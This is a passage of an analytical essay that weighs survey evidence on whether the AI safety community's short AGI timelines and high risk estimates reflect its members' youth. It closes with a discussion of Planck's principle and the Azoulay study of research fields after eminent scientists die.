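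However, the surveys are a poor test of the idea about failed booms. The median respondent in 2016 had a career of only six years, so few respondents can have been working when enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the late 1980s. We can't learn much about people who lived through that collapse by comparing researchers with three and twelve years' experience. The short careers also count against the idea, because the typical machine learning researcher of 2016 had no more memory of a failed boom than a typical member of the AI safety community, but still expected to wait about 45 years. Lacking that memory therefore can't be enough to produce a short timeline.

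A survey from the 1970s points the same way. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed computer scientists who had seen at most one AI boom end in disappointment, and most of them thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The confident young scientists of the 1950s and 60s were the ones who published predictions. Michie's survey covered about ten times as many people as the few early public forecasts that historians of the subject usually quote, and it suggests that the same generation was more cautious than those forecasts imply.

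Small differences between age groups would be hard to see, because researchers' answers vary so much with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, who had worked in their area for a median of five years. Half of them estimated how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the others estimated the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a wait of 34 years and the second group's a wait of 17. Asking about automating every occupation, instead of every task, moved the date from 2047 to 2116.

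Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, used the median where earlier analysts had used the mean, and arrived at a forecast of 2073. Individual researchers disagreed even more. A quarter of them thought full automation by 2048 was less than 1% likely, and another quarter thought it was more than 60% likely. This disagreement makes the views of AI researchers an unreliable standard for calling anyone's timeline short.

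### New systems and changes of mind

The remaining explanation is that young people spend more time with the latest models, in which case they would be responding to evidence. Surveys of AI timelines seldom record how much respondents use AI, so the best available test is to see what happens to timelines when everyone gets access to better systems at once.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided one. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers thought HLMI was 50% likely barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved to 2047. Researchers' ages can't have changed enough in a year to explain that. Grace and colleagues did invite authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but this seems to have made no notable difference to the answers. The technology had changed, and so had the amount of attention people were paying to it.

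The same figures are further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. If a group's ages stay about the same from one survey to the next and everyone expects AI at the end of their own life, the group's predicted date should move one year later every year, and should have reached 2068 by 2023.

Zhang and colleagues compared the 2019 answers of 49 researchers with the same people's answers from 2016, and found that their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The expected wait had grown by more than ten years while the respondents aged by about three. If ageing were the cause, each year of age would have added roughly three years to the wait, which is hard to believe. The change was not statistically significant and may be noise, since a group this small, followed for such a short period, can show little about the effect of ageing.

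Individuals can change their minds just as abruptly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He gave the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Patel was less than a year older than when he held the longer timeline, so his age and his memory of past AI booms probably don't explain the shift.

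Knowing the technology well doesn't lead everyone to the same timeline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil follows the same systems as the people who disagree with him but interprets them differently. A critic who wanted to attribute his timeline to his age would need a different argument from the one used for everyone else.

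The community's median age rose by about six years between 2014 and 2024, while its timelines became shorter, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument would predict. Ageing could still have lengthened timelines a little while new AI systems shortened them a lot, but a fall in age can't explain the overall change.

### What people in AI safety expect

The community's timelines are a little longer than even its own members think. In 2024, Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers whether they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, within five years. Respondents, most of whom were under 30, rated their agreement on a five-point scale and then guessed how the community in general would answer. They generally did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly thought that others in the community did.

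So a visitor who asks one member what the others believe will probably hear too early a date. The mistake could also reinforce itself if newcomers adopt what they take to be the prevailing view, which a 50-year-old could do as easily as a 22-year-old. This can't have gone very far by 2024, though, because the respondents' own views would then have matched what they believed about each other.

A five-year cutoff can miss people with short timelines. Someone who in 2024 thought AGI 50% likely by 2031 would have disagreed with the statement, despite having a much shorter timeline than the researchers who had just given a date of 2047.

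In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave more precise dates for AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent thought this 50% likely by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Only 22% thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2030. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work, because they expected robots to take longer than software.

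These are some of the most senior people in the field. If inexperience were the cause of short timelines, one would expect the field's leaders to have longer ones, but their median of seven years is still fairly short. The published summary gives no ages, so they may still be young compared with leaders elsewhere. They are also a selected group. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular cluster of views, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then reported what they thought. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

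Other groups asked in 2026 gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute's definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, which should lead to earlier dates than the safety leaders' definition, but it also required AI to outperform 90% of the professionals in each occupation, which should lead to later ones.

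Another group of professionals, however, expected AGI a year earlier than the safety leaders did. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of people concerned with national security, the median best guess was 2032. People can evidently arrive at short timelines without going through an AI safety club.

### How much age could explain

There are 17 years between the safety leaders' 2033 and the panel of experts' 2050. It is possible to work out how much of such a gap could come from one group simply having more young people in it. Let *Y* be the average date that younger people give and *O* the average date that older people give. If a share *s* of a group is young, the group's average date is

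*sY* + (1 − *s*)*O* = *O* − *s*(*O* − *Y*).

Now assume that the community differs from a reference group only in its share of young people. Subtracting one average from the other gets rid of the *O* at the front and leaves

shift = (young share in the community − young share in the reference group) × (*O* − *Y*).

Suppose that 65% of the community and 40% of the reference group are young, and that older people expect AGI three years later than younger ones. The community's youth would then make its average forecast nine months earlier (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 years).

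Those numbers are invented, but the 2016 survey provides a measured gap to replace the three years. In that survey, the expected wait grew by about 10% for each standard deviation of seniority. If younger and older people are two standard deviations apart on average, the older group's wait would be about 21% longer. Two is a generous assumption, since dividing a bell-shaped group into a younger and an older part puts the averages about 1.6 apart. If older people expect to wait 24 years, as the expert panel did in 2026, younger people would expect to wait just under 20. The table keeps the invented shares of 65% and 40% and gives the resulting shift, along with the shifts at the two ends of the survey's margin of error.

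| Assumption about the gap | Older people's date minus younger people's | Effect on the community's average date |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3 years | 0.75 years earlier |
| 2016 survey, best estimate | 4 years | 1 year earlier |
| 2016 survey, upper end | 12 years | 3 years earlier |
| 2016 survey, lower end | −9 years | 2.3 years later |
| Gap needed to explain all 17 years | 68 years | 17 years earlier |

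The last row is impossible. If young people expected AGI 68 years sooner than their elders and the whole reference group averaged 2050, the young people would have to expect it in 2009. Changing the assumed shares of young people changes the required gap, but even if everybody in the community were young and everybody in the reference group old, it would still be 17 years. None of the surveys of researchers has found a gap near that size with any confidence.

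The calculation assumes that young people in the community think like young people elsewhere, which is almost certainly false. AI safety attracts people who already expect AGI soon, and this selection effect can be far bigger than an age effect. In a class of 20-year-olds, a quarter might expect AGI in 10 years and the rest in 40, for an average of 32.5 years. If those who expect it in 10 years are ten times as likely as the others to go into AI safety, they will make up 77% of the recruits, and the recruits' average will be about 17 years. Selection alone would lower the average by almost 16 years, since everyone is the same age and nobody has changed their mind.

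These numbers are also invented, but the explanation could be tested. Groups that run introductory courses on AI safety could ask students for their timelines in the first week, then find out a few years later who had stayed in the field. If selection is the main cause, the students who stayed will have started the course with shorter timelines than their classmates. If youth is the main cause, the young students, including those who left the field, will have started with much shorter timelines than older people taking the same course.

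## Whether the young are more afraid of AI

A person can expect powerful AI soon and look forward to it, so short timelines don't settle whether the AI safety community is unduly frightened. But the community does rate the danger highly. The 59 people who answered the survey before the February 2026 summit gave a median 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100, from AI or any other cause. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause either outcome within 100 years. The questions differ, but critics who blame the community's fears on youth need youth to explain much of that gap.

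### High estimates and alarmism

Alarmism is fear beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose that younger researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and older ones at 5%. The younger researchers are alarmist if the evidence supports 5%, but if it supports 10%, the older ones are complacent, and if it supports 30%, both groups are. The gap between the groups is the same in each case, so a survey that finds higher estimates among the young doesn't show whether they are alarmist.

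The estimates are also sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. People who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave far lower numbers. A twofold difference between age groups is therefore weak evidence of a difference in temperament.

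People who give a high estimate of the risk are not always very afraid of it, either. In the 2023 survey, 58% of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In answer to another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently some researchers think that the risk is real but that other people worry about it for bad reasons. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them, and concludes that existential threats are not their main concern. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since someone can believe there is a small chance of extinction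 and still worry more about deepfakes.

Young people also have more years of life to lose. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next 50 years, with the risk spread evenly over the period. The 25-year-old would otherwise live another 60 years. She would lose 35 years on average if the catastrophe happened, so her expected loss is 3.5 years. The 70-year-old would otherwise live another 15 years. The chance of a catastrophe in that time is 3%, and he would lose 7.5 years on average if it happened then, so his expected loss is less than three months. She could reasonably be much more frightened than he is, even though they agree about the risk.

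### What AI researchers think, by age and experience

The main evidence that newer researchers worry more comes from the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022, which went to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the EA Forum, compares respondents with five years' experience or less to those with more. The newer researchers rated the risks higher and were more likely to want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The size of the difference varied by question.

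The post shows these differences in bar charts and doesn't adjust for other ways the two groups might differ. The samples were also small, because AI Impacts asked only some respondents each question. In 2022, 149 people gave a probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 162 gave a probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI. If half of each sample had five years' experience or less, the groups would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

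Another difficulty is that the post counts how many people gave a probability of at least 5%. The median answer to the first of those questions was exactly 5%, so many respondents must have been close to that threshold. If newer researchers typically answered 5% and older ones 4%, the two groups would look very different on the chart while hardly disagreeing. The post describes its findings as directional, which seems right.

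Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, spoke to more than 100 academics about AI safety and found the less experienced ones more sympathetic. That agrees with the survey, although some junior academics may have found it easier to talk to a fellow student.

Interviews from a few months before the survey gave a different result. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) analyses 40- to 60-minute interviews with 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to the same two conferences. Gates presented two arguments for concern: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Researchers counted as sympathetic if they thought both arguments valid.

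Age, which Gates estimated from graduation dates, made little difference. The researchers who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. They also had a lower average h-index, a measure of citations (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). An h-index can only rise over a career, so their lower average may partly reflect their age.

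Sympathy was more common at higher-ranked universities, with a moderate correlation of 0.37 among the 67 academics for whom Gates had data on both. University rank accounts for roughly 14% of the variation in sympathy. Gates examined many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the weaker correlations are probably due to chance, but chance alone would produce one this strong only about twice in a thousand tries. This correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to people who don't know the field well.

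The interviews have their own weaknesses. Gates argued the case for the risks to the researchers and wanted them to take it seriously. Gates also skipped some questions when interviewees seemed frustrated, and the person who classified most of the answers knew who had given them. No interviewee was older than 56, so we can learn little from the interviews about people near retirement. Interviewees could also agree that an argument was valid without thinking that disaster was likely.

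In the survey, less experienced researchers were more concerned about AI, while in the interviews, younger researchers were very slightly more sceptical. Age and experience usually go together among AI researchers, so a strong effect of either should have appeared in both studies. Both studies also predate ChatGPT.

### Other reasons why newer researchers might worry more

Even if the difference in the 2022 survey is real, inexperience is only one possible cause. Another is exposure to the arguments, since people who have encountered them seem more concerned at every level of experience. In the same survey, researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence were more worried about it.

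*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked more closely at exposure to AI safety ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in or studied machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The difference was larger on whether "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI. Among those familiar with research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

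Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but worry could also lead people to read about the subject. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in which Field took part, who knew the vocabulary and worried a great deal. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, those ten people alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. Field reports years of experience by occupation but not by opinion, so the survey can't show whether newer researchers were more worried.

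Field also gave participants a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, but this barely changed their opinions. A longer event at Harvard in March 2026 had more effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a discussion in which Greg Kestin raised objections. Of the 89 who answered both times, 15 had known only a little about the subject. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Among the 32 who already knew a great deal, 22% raised their estimates and 3% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

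People would show this pattern if they over-react to arguments that are new to them, but also if they learn most from such arguments. Some may have wanted to please the speaker. Familiarity had no clear relationship with people's estimates before the event, so it isn't obvious that newcomers in general are more worried.

Exposure also looks like a poor explanation for the difference in the AI Impacts survey. The newer researchers would have to have heard more about AI risk than their seniors, but among Gates's interviewees the senior people were somewhat more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment.

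Newer researchers may also work in different parts of AI. Gates found more sympathy in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, than in computer vision, though Gates called the data on sub-fields chaotic. A sub-field can explain a difference between two groups only to the extent of

(difference in the share who work in it) × (difference in how many of its members worry).

If 30% of newer researchers and 20% of older ones worked in reinforcement learning, and researchers in that field were 20 percentage points more likely than others to be worried about AI, this would make newer researchers 2 points more likely to be worried than older ones. Several such differences could add up, but one alone is unlikely to matter much.

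A cohort effect is more plausible. Researchers with five years' experience or less in 2022 entered the field in about 2017 or later, when neural networks were already beating other methods. Someone who started in 2000 watched neural networks struggle for a decade. If this explains the difference, the newer researchers of 2022 should still be more worried today than those who started earlier, even though many of them now have nine years' experience. If they became less worried than others as they gained experience, that would better support the critics.

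Older researchers may also be reluctant to believe that their life's work is dangerous. If so, people in industry might be less worried than academics, because their salaries depend on AI products. In the 2022 survey, academics were more worried about extinction in general, while people in industry were more worried about losing control of AI. Gates found no difference in sympathy between the two groups. Younger people also have careers to protect, and a 25-year-old who has spent three years on AI safety fellowships has a personal stake in the risk being real.

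The last complication is that people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compared the 524 participants in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers with a random sample of non-participants. A third of the participants were PhD students, compared with a fifth of the non-participants, and the participants' average h-index was 14, compared with 20. If worried students were especially keen to reply, that would create a difference between students and professors in the results, but having too many students in the sample would not by itself.

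The bias could also run the other way. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptical professors refuse more often than sceptical students do, the professors who respond will seem more worried than professors in general, and the survey will understate the difference between the generations. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to prevent this and found no sign of a large bias, but people could still leave once they saw the questions.

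### How much inexperience could explain

Even a real difference between newer and older researchers would explain little of the community's high estimates of risk. The summit attendees' average estimate was 34%, about 20 points above the 14.4% average among AI researchers asked about the next 100 years. The previous section's calculation for timelines can be applied to this gap, using averages instead of medians and again assuming that 65% of the community and 40% of the comparison group are young. If young people's estimates were twice as high as older people's, at 20% and 10%, the community's larger share of young people would raise its average by 2.5 points relative to the comparison group (0.25 × 10).

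For this to explain all 20 points, young people's estimates would have to be about 78 points higher than older people's. Since the overall average is 14.4%, the older researchers' average estimate would then have to be below zero. As with timelines, selection is the likelier explanation.

### Age and priorities in effective altruism

Surveys of effective altruists offer another test, since they record both age and how much priority people give to AI risk. But priority differs from fear, because two people could agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe and disagree about whether preventing it should come before preventing malaria.

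Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, analysed about 3,000 responses from 2022 and found that younger people were more inclined to favour longtermist causes, which mainly concern the long-run future, over helping people today. This held after adjusting for gender, ethnicity, student status, country, year of joining and how engaged people were with the movement. But the longtermist score combined AI risk with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, so the result isn't specific to AI.

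In the same analysis, older members agreed less that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and were less comfortable with projects that have a low probability of a large effect. This might explain why they differ, because people who held that view and were comfortable with such projects tended to give AI risk a higher priority. Both attitudes concern ethics or how to act under uncertainty, so an older member who rejects them might rank AI lower without thinking it any safer.

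The 2024 survey gives the critics less support. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) analyzed about 1,850 responses using nearly the same personal characteristics. Engagement was the strongest predictor of people's priorities, and Pedersen and Moss list no effect of age among their main findings. They also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among broad types of cause. Highly engaged people gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, and less engaged people gave 29.7%. Age had no substantial relationship with how people divided the resources.

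The earlier age effect may have partly reflected who happened to reply, or it may not have appeared in the 2024 analysis because that analysis measured priorities differently. The change over time is easier to interpret. AI risk has risen steadily as a priority since the survey first asked about it, over a decade in which the typical respondent's age rose by about six years. Engagement could matter because committed members hear more about AI risk, or because people who already care about it become more committed. Critics may be less interested in age than in the finding that people who gave AI risk a high priority tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, a view that older people can hold too.

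### Age and worry among the public

General research on age and risk gives no obvious reason to expect young people to be more afraid of AI. Surveys in many countries find that people describe themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older. If that applied to AI, older people would be more cautious about it. But willingness to take a risk is different from judging how large the risk is, so a person who takes risks when skiing can still think that AI will end badly.

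The clearest comparison between young people and the wider public comes from two surveys that used the same statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the statement in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024), about 40% of 273 students agreed.

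A 30-point difference is far too large to be chance, and it is the opposite of what the critics would expect. But age isn't necessarily the cause, because Harvard students are unusual in other ways too, and the surveys were done a year apart with different methods. A better test would be to ask one representative sample separate questions about jobs, social harms and extinction, and compare the answers by age.

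The students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely than the others to agree with the statement. The class may have persuaded them, or worried students may have been more likely to enrol.

An age difference in general worry about AI would not show that any age group was more afraid of extinction, because it could come entirely from worries about jobs or elections. A retired person has no job for AI to take, while a student may have chosen a degree that AI is making less useful. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that American adults' concern, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.3 for AI's influence on elections, 4.6 for the threat to jobs and 4.4 for robots becoming sentient. Sentient robots are about as close as these questions come to the community's fears. Concern about them had the lowest average of the three, but 22% of respondents chose "extremely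 concerned".

Non-specialists are also concerned about controlling AI. In 2018, a representative sample of American adults rated making AI safe and aligned with human values as more important than machine learning researchers did in the 2019 survey.

The audience at the Harvard event was even more worried. Before Soares spoke, the median answer put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 40% and 60%, compared with 25% among the summit attendees. The question asked people to assume that nobody intervened to slow the companies down, which would raise estimates. Kestin and Soares did not ask for ages, but only 13 of the 89 respondents were students. The same number were retired, and about half had jobs outside academia. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were hardly typical of the public.

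### Eminent researchers on both sides

The best-known people who warn about AI are not young. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, was 75 when he began warning publicly about AI in 2023. Yoshua Bengio was in his late fifties when he changed his mind. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was already arguing in 2014, in his early fifties, that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. When Grace and colleagues showed researchers a summary of that argument in 2023, 54% said the problem it described was very important or among the most important in the field, though they generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

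These three know the technology extremely well, have decades of experience and are still worried, so the young and the ignorant are not the only people who take the risk seriously. Hinton and Bengio also helped to create the methods they now warn about, which counts against the idea that researchers can't see danger in their own life's work.

We can't tell from these three cases whether older researchers worry as much as younger ones on average. If only 5% of 1,000 senior researchers were seriously concerned, there would still be 50 of them, and those 50 could sign many open letters. Journalists also have more reason to interview a Nobel laureate who thinks his invention might kill everyone than a colleague who thinks it won't. Nor can we tell from the three why a particular 23-year-old is worried. A student may share Hinton's view because all her friends hold it, even if he reached it after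 a lifetime of building neural networks.

Changes of mind are more informative than a list of names because a person's birth year, training and reputation are the same before and after. Hinton and Bengio became more worried while AI was improving quickly, which would be a good reason to worry more. Another possible explanation is that scientists near the end of their careers have less to lose by making dramatic claims, but that would need its own evidence.

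Senior sceptics are just as easy to find. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Field contrasts him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. LeCun is only a few years older than Bengio and worked on the same methods through the decades when they had little support. Age and experience are therefore very unlikely to explain why LeCun and Bengio disagree about risk.

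## Whether fields open up when their leading scientists die

Defenders of a young community can argue that established experts, as a group, hold back new ideas for as long as they are around. The physicist Max Planck gave the best-known version of this claim in 1948, when he wrote that a new scientific truth wins not by persuading its opponents but "because its opponents eventually die" and the next generation has known it from the start. This is Planck's principle, which people usually shorten to the joke that science advances one funeral at a time.

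Thomas Kuhn made a similar idea famous in 1962. As *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) summarises his account, scientists mostly do "normal science" within a stable framework, until anomalies undermine the framework and a revolution replaces it. Scientists who built their careers on the old framework may never accept the new one, so the change may have to wait until they retire or die. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) describes a simulation of this. Neighbouring scientists who favour the same theory make each other more and more certain, and the community never agrees. If scientists die often enough, and each replacement picks a theory in proportion to its current support, the community can reach a consensus. This can happen even when no outside influence favours either theory, so the community could settle on the wrong one.

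Planck's principle could be true of individual scientists or of whole fields. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports that research has not found older scientists notably worse at accepting revolutionary ideas. A field might still change direction when its leader dies, even if nobody in it has changed their mind. The main evidence on fields comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died early.

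### How the study worked

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 "stars", about 5% of the academic life scientists in the United States. A scientist qualified by meeting any one of eight criteria. Some were based on achievement over a whole career, such as very high grant income, very high citations, 17 or more patents, or election to the National Academy of Sciences. Others were based on great promise earlier on, such as winning a prize for young investigators.

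Of these stars, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age was 61. At least 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly.

The team next identified the sub-fields each star had worked in. They used PubMed, a database of biomedical research that lists the articles most closely related to any given paper by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords assigned by professional indexers. They did not use co-authorship or citations, because those were among the things they wanted to measure. They took every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, a position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory, and treated each paper's related articles as a sub-field. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003, had 12 such papers. One of them, on how yeast forms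 spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 sub-fields, which contained 76 articles on average by the year of the star's death.

To find a comparison for each sub-field, the team then looked for papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who had finished his PhD within a year of Herskowitz. The team found 31,142 comparison sub-fields and assigned each one the date of death of the deceased star it was matched with.

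The team removed the stars' own papers and sorted the rest into two groups. A paper counted as a collaborator's if any identified author had ever written with the star, and as a non-collaborator's otherwise. They then modelled the expected number of papers in each sub-field and year as

exp(*b*₁ × after + *b*₂ × after × died + controls).

Here "after" is 1 in the years following the death (or the borrowed date) and 0 before it, and "died" is 1 if the sub-field lost its star and 0 otherwise. The controls account for each sub-field's usual size, its age and the calendar year. If we divide the change in the sub-fields that lost a star by the change in the others, everything cancels except exp(*b*₂), so exp(*b*₂) − 1 is the effect of the death.

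The result is a relative change, which popular accounts tend to miss. Suppose non-collaborators' output falls from 10 papers a year to 9 where the star died, and from 10 to 8 in the matched sub-fields. This counts as a 12.5% rise, since 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, even though output fell in both groups. Something similar happened in the real data. Each sub-field is built around a paper from a few years before the death, so activity in both groups peaked at about that time and then declined, but it declined more slowly where the star had died.

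### What happened after the deaths

In the final, published results, papers by collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison sub-fields, and papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. In the first working paper, from December 2015, Azoulay and colleagues had reported a rise of 8.0% for non-collaborators and a fall of about a third for collaborators. That fall was larger mainly because they had counted the stars' own papers.

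Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers in these sub-fields, so the drop in their output reduced the total by about 2.3%, while the rise among non-collaborators increased it by about 7.6%. The net gain should be about 5%. The team's estimate for all authors was 5.2%, which was not quite statistically significant.

Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in the average sub-field, so a rise of 8.6% is only one extra paper every three or four years. The citations to the new work are more striking. The table groups non-collaborators' papers by how many citations they eventually received compared with other papers of the same year.

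| Citations compared with papers of the same year | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +0.8% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3.1% (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The two sets of sub-fields followed similar paths before the deaths, then moved further apart each year. After five years the non-collaborators' gains fully made up for the collaborators' losses, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

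The newcomers mostly worked on the sub-field's central topics. They drew on more recent research, often from outside the sub-field, and were less likely to build on the star's own work. They didn't usually overturn existing work, so these changes weren't revolutions in Kuhn's sense. In the online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues scored each paper by whether later work cites it instead of its predecessors, which suggests it has displaced them, or alongside them. Stars' deaths had no effect on the number of papers scored as most disruptive.

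### How firm the numbers are

Sudden deaths give the cleanest test, because a star who is ill for years can arrange who takes over. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 13.7% after expected deaths but by only 2.6% after sudden ones, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. The estimates are imprecise, so the true effects might be the same. Among the most cited 1% of papers, the rise was between 35% and 40% in both cases, so the finding about influential papers is firmer than the well-known overall rise of 8.6%.

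The size of the effect also depends on how the team grouped the papers. When they treated all of a star's sub-fields as a single field, the rise was 28.3%. The article calls this "quite similar" to the main result, but it is more than three times as large. When they used only one comparison sub-field for each sub-field that lost a star, the rise was about 5% and no longer significant. All of these estimates are positive, but they vary too much to give a precise size for the effect.

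Later researchers have mostly built on the study instead of repeating it. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), for example, reuses the study's sub-fields and finds that ideas that have spread less widely are more likely to suddenly stop attracting citations. It doesn't test whether the original study's result holds in other sciences.

### Why outsiders stayed away

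The study gives little support to the suspicion that stars use their power over funding and journals to keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, and only three others edited journals. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that it is comforting to imagine "some evildoer behind the scenes" when a journal rejects your paper.

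Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging someone so prominent put outsiders off. Papers by non-collaborators rose 13.3% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and 3.7% after the deaths of the others. In the appendix, however, the rise was about 3% and not statistically significant for the most distinguished stars, the members of the National Academies and the investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. If eminence alone deters people, those sub-fields should have opened up the most.

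The star's circle may also have kept outsiders away after the star died. To test this, the team compared the sub-fields of the more highly cited half of the stars on six measures of how much the circle controlled or how close-knit it was.

| Measure, before the star's death | Rise in non-collaborators' papers where it was low | Where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14.3% | −7.5% |
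| Editorials written by collaborators (a sign of influence at journals) | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Collaborators' share of the sub-field's NIH funding | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| Similarity of the sub-field's articles to each other | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of references to work within the sub-field | 17.5% | 10.1% |
| Tendency of co-authors to work with each other's co-authors | 13.8% | 6.6% |

All six comparisons point the same way, which is suggestive, but most of the differences are not statistically significant. The −7.5% comes from fewer than a tenth of the sub-fields, and the true figure could be between a fall of about 23% and a rise of about 11%. The comparisons are also correlational, so other differences between close-knit and loose sub-fields may explain the results. Among the less cited stars, the pattern was inconsistent and sometimes reversed. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) goes too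 far in saying that no influx occurred where the star's former collaborators kept their influence over journals or funding. Where they had more influence over journals, non-collaborators' papers still rose by an estimated 9%.

### Outsiders of every age

*Innovation by Displacement* describes the study as "empirically confirming Planck's claim". But Planck's claim was about a new generation, and the people who moved into these sub-fields were not especially young.

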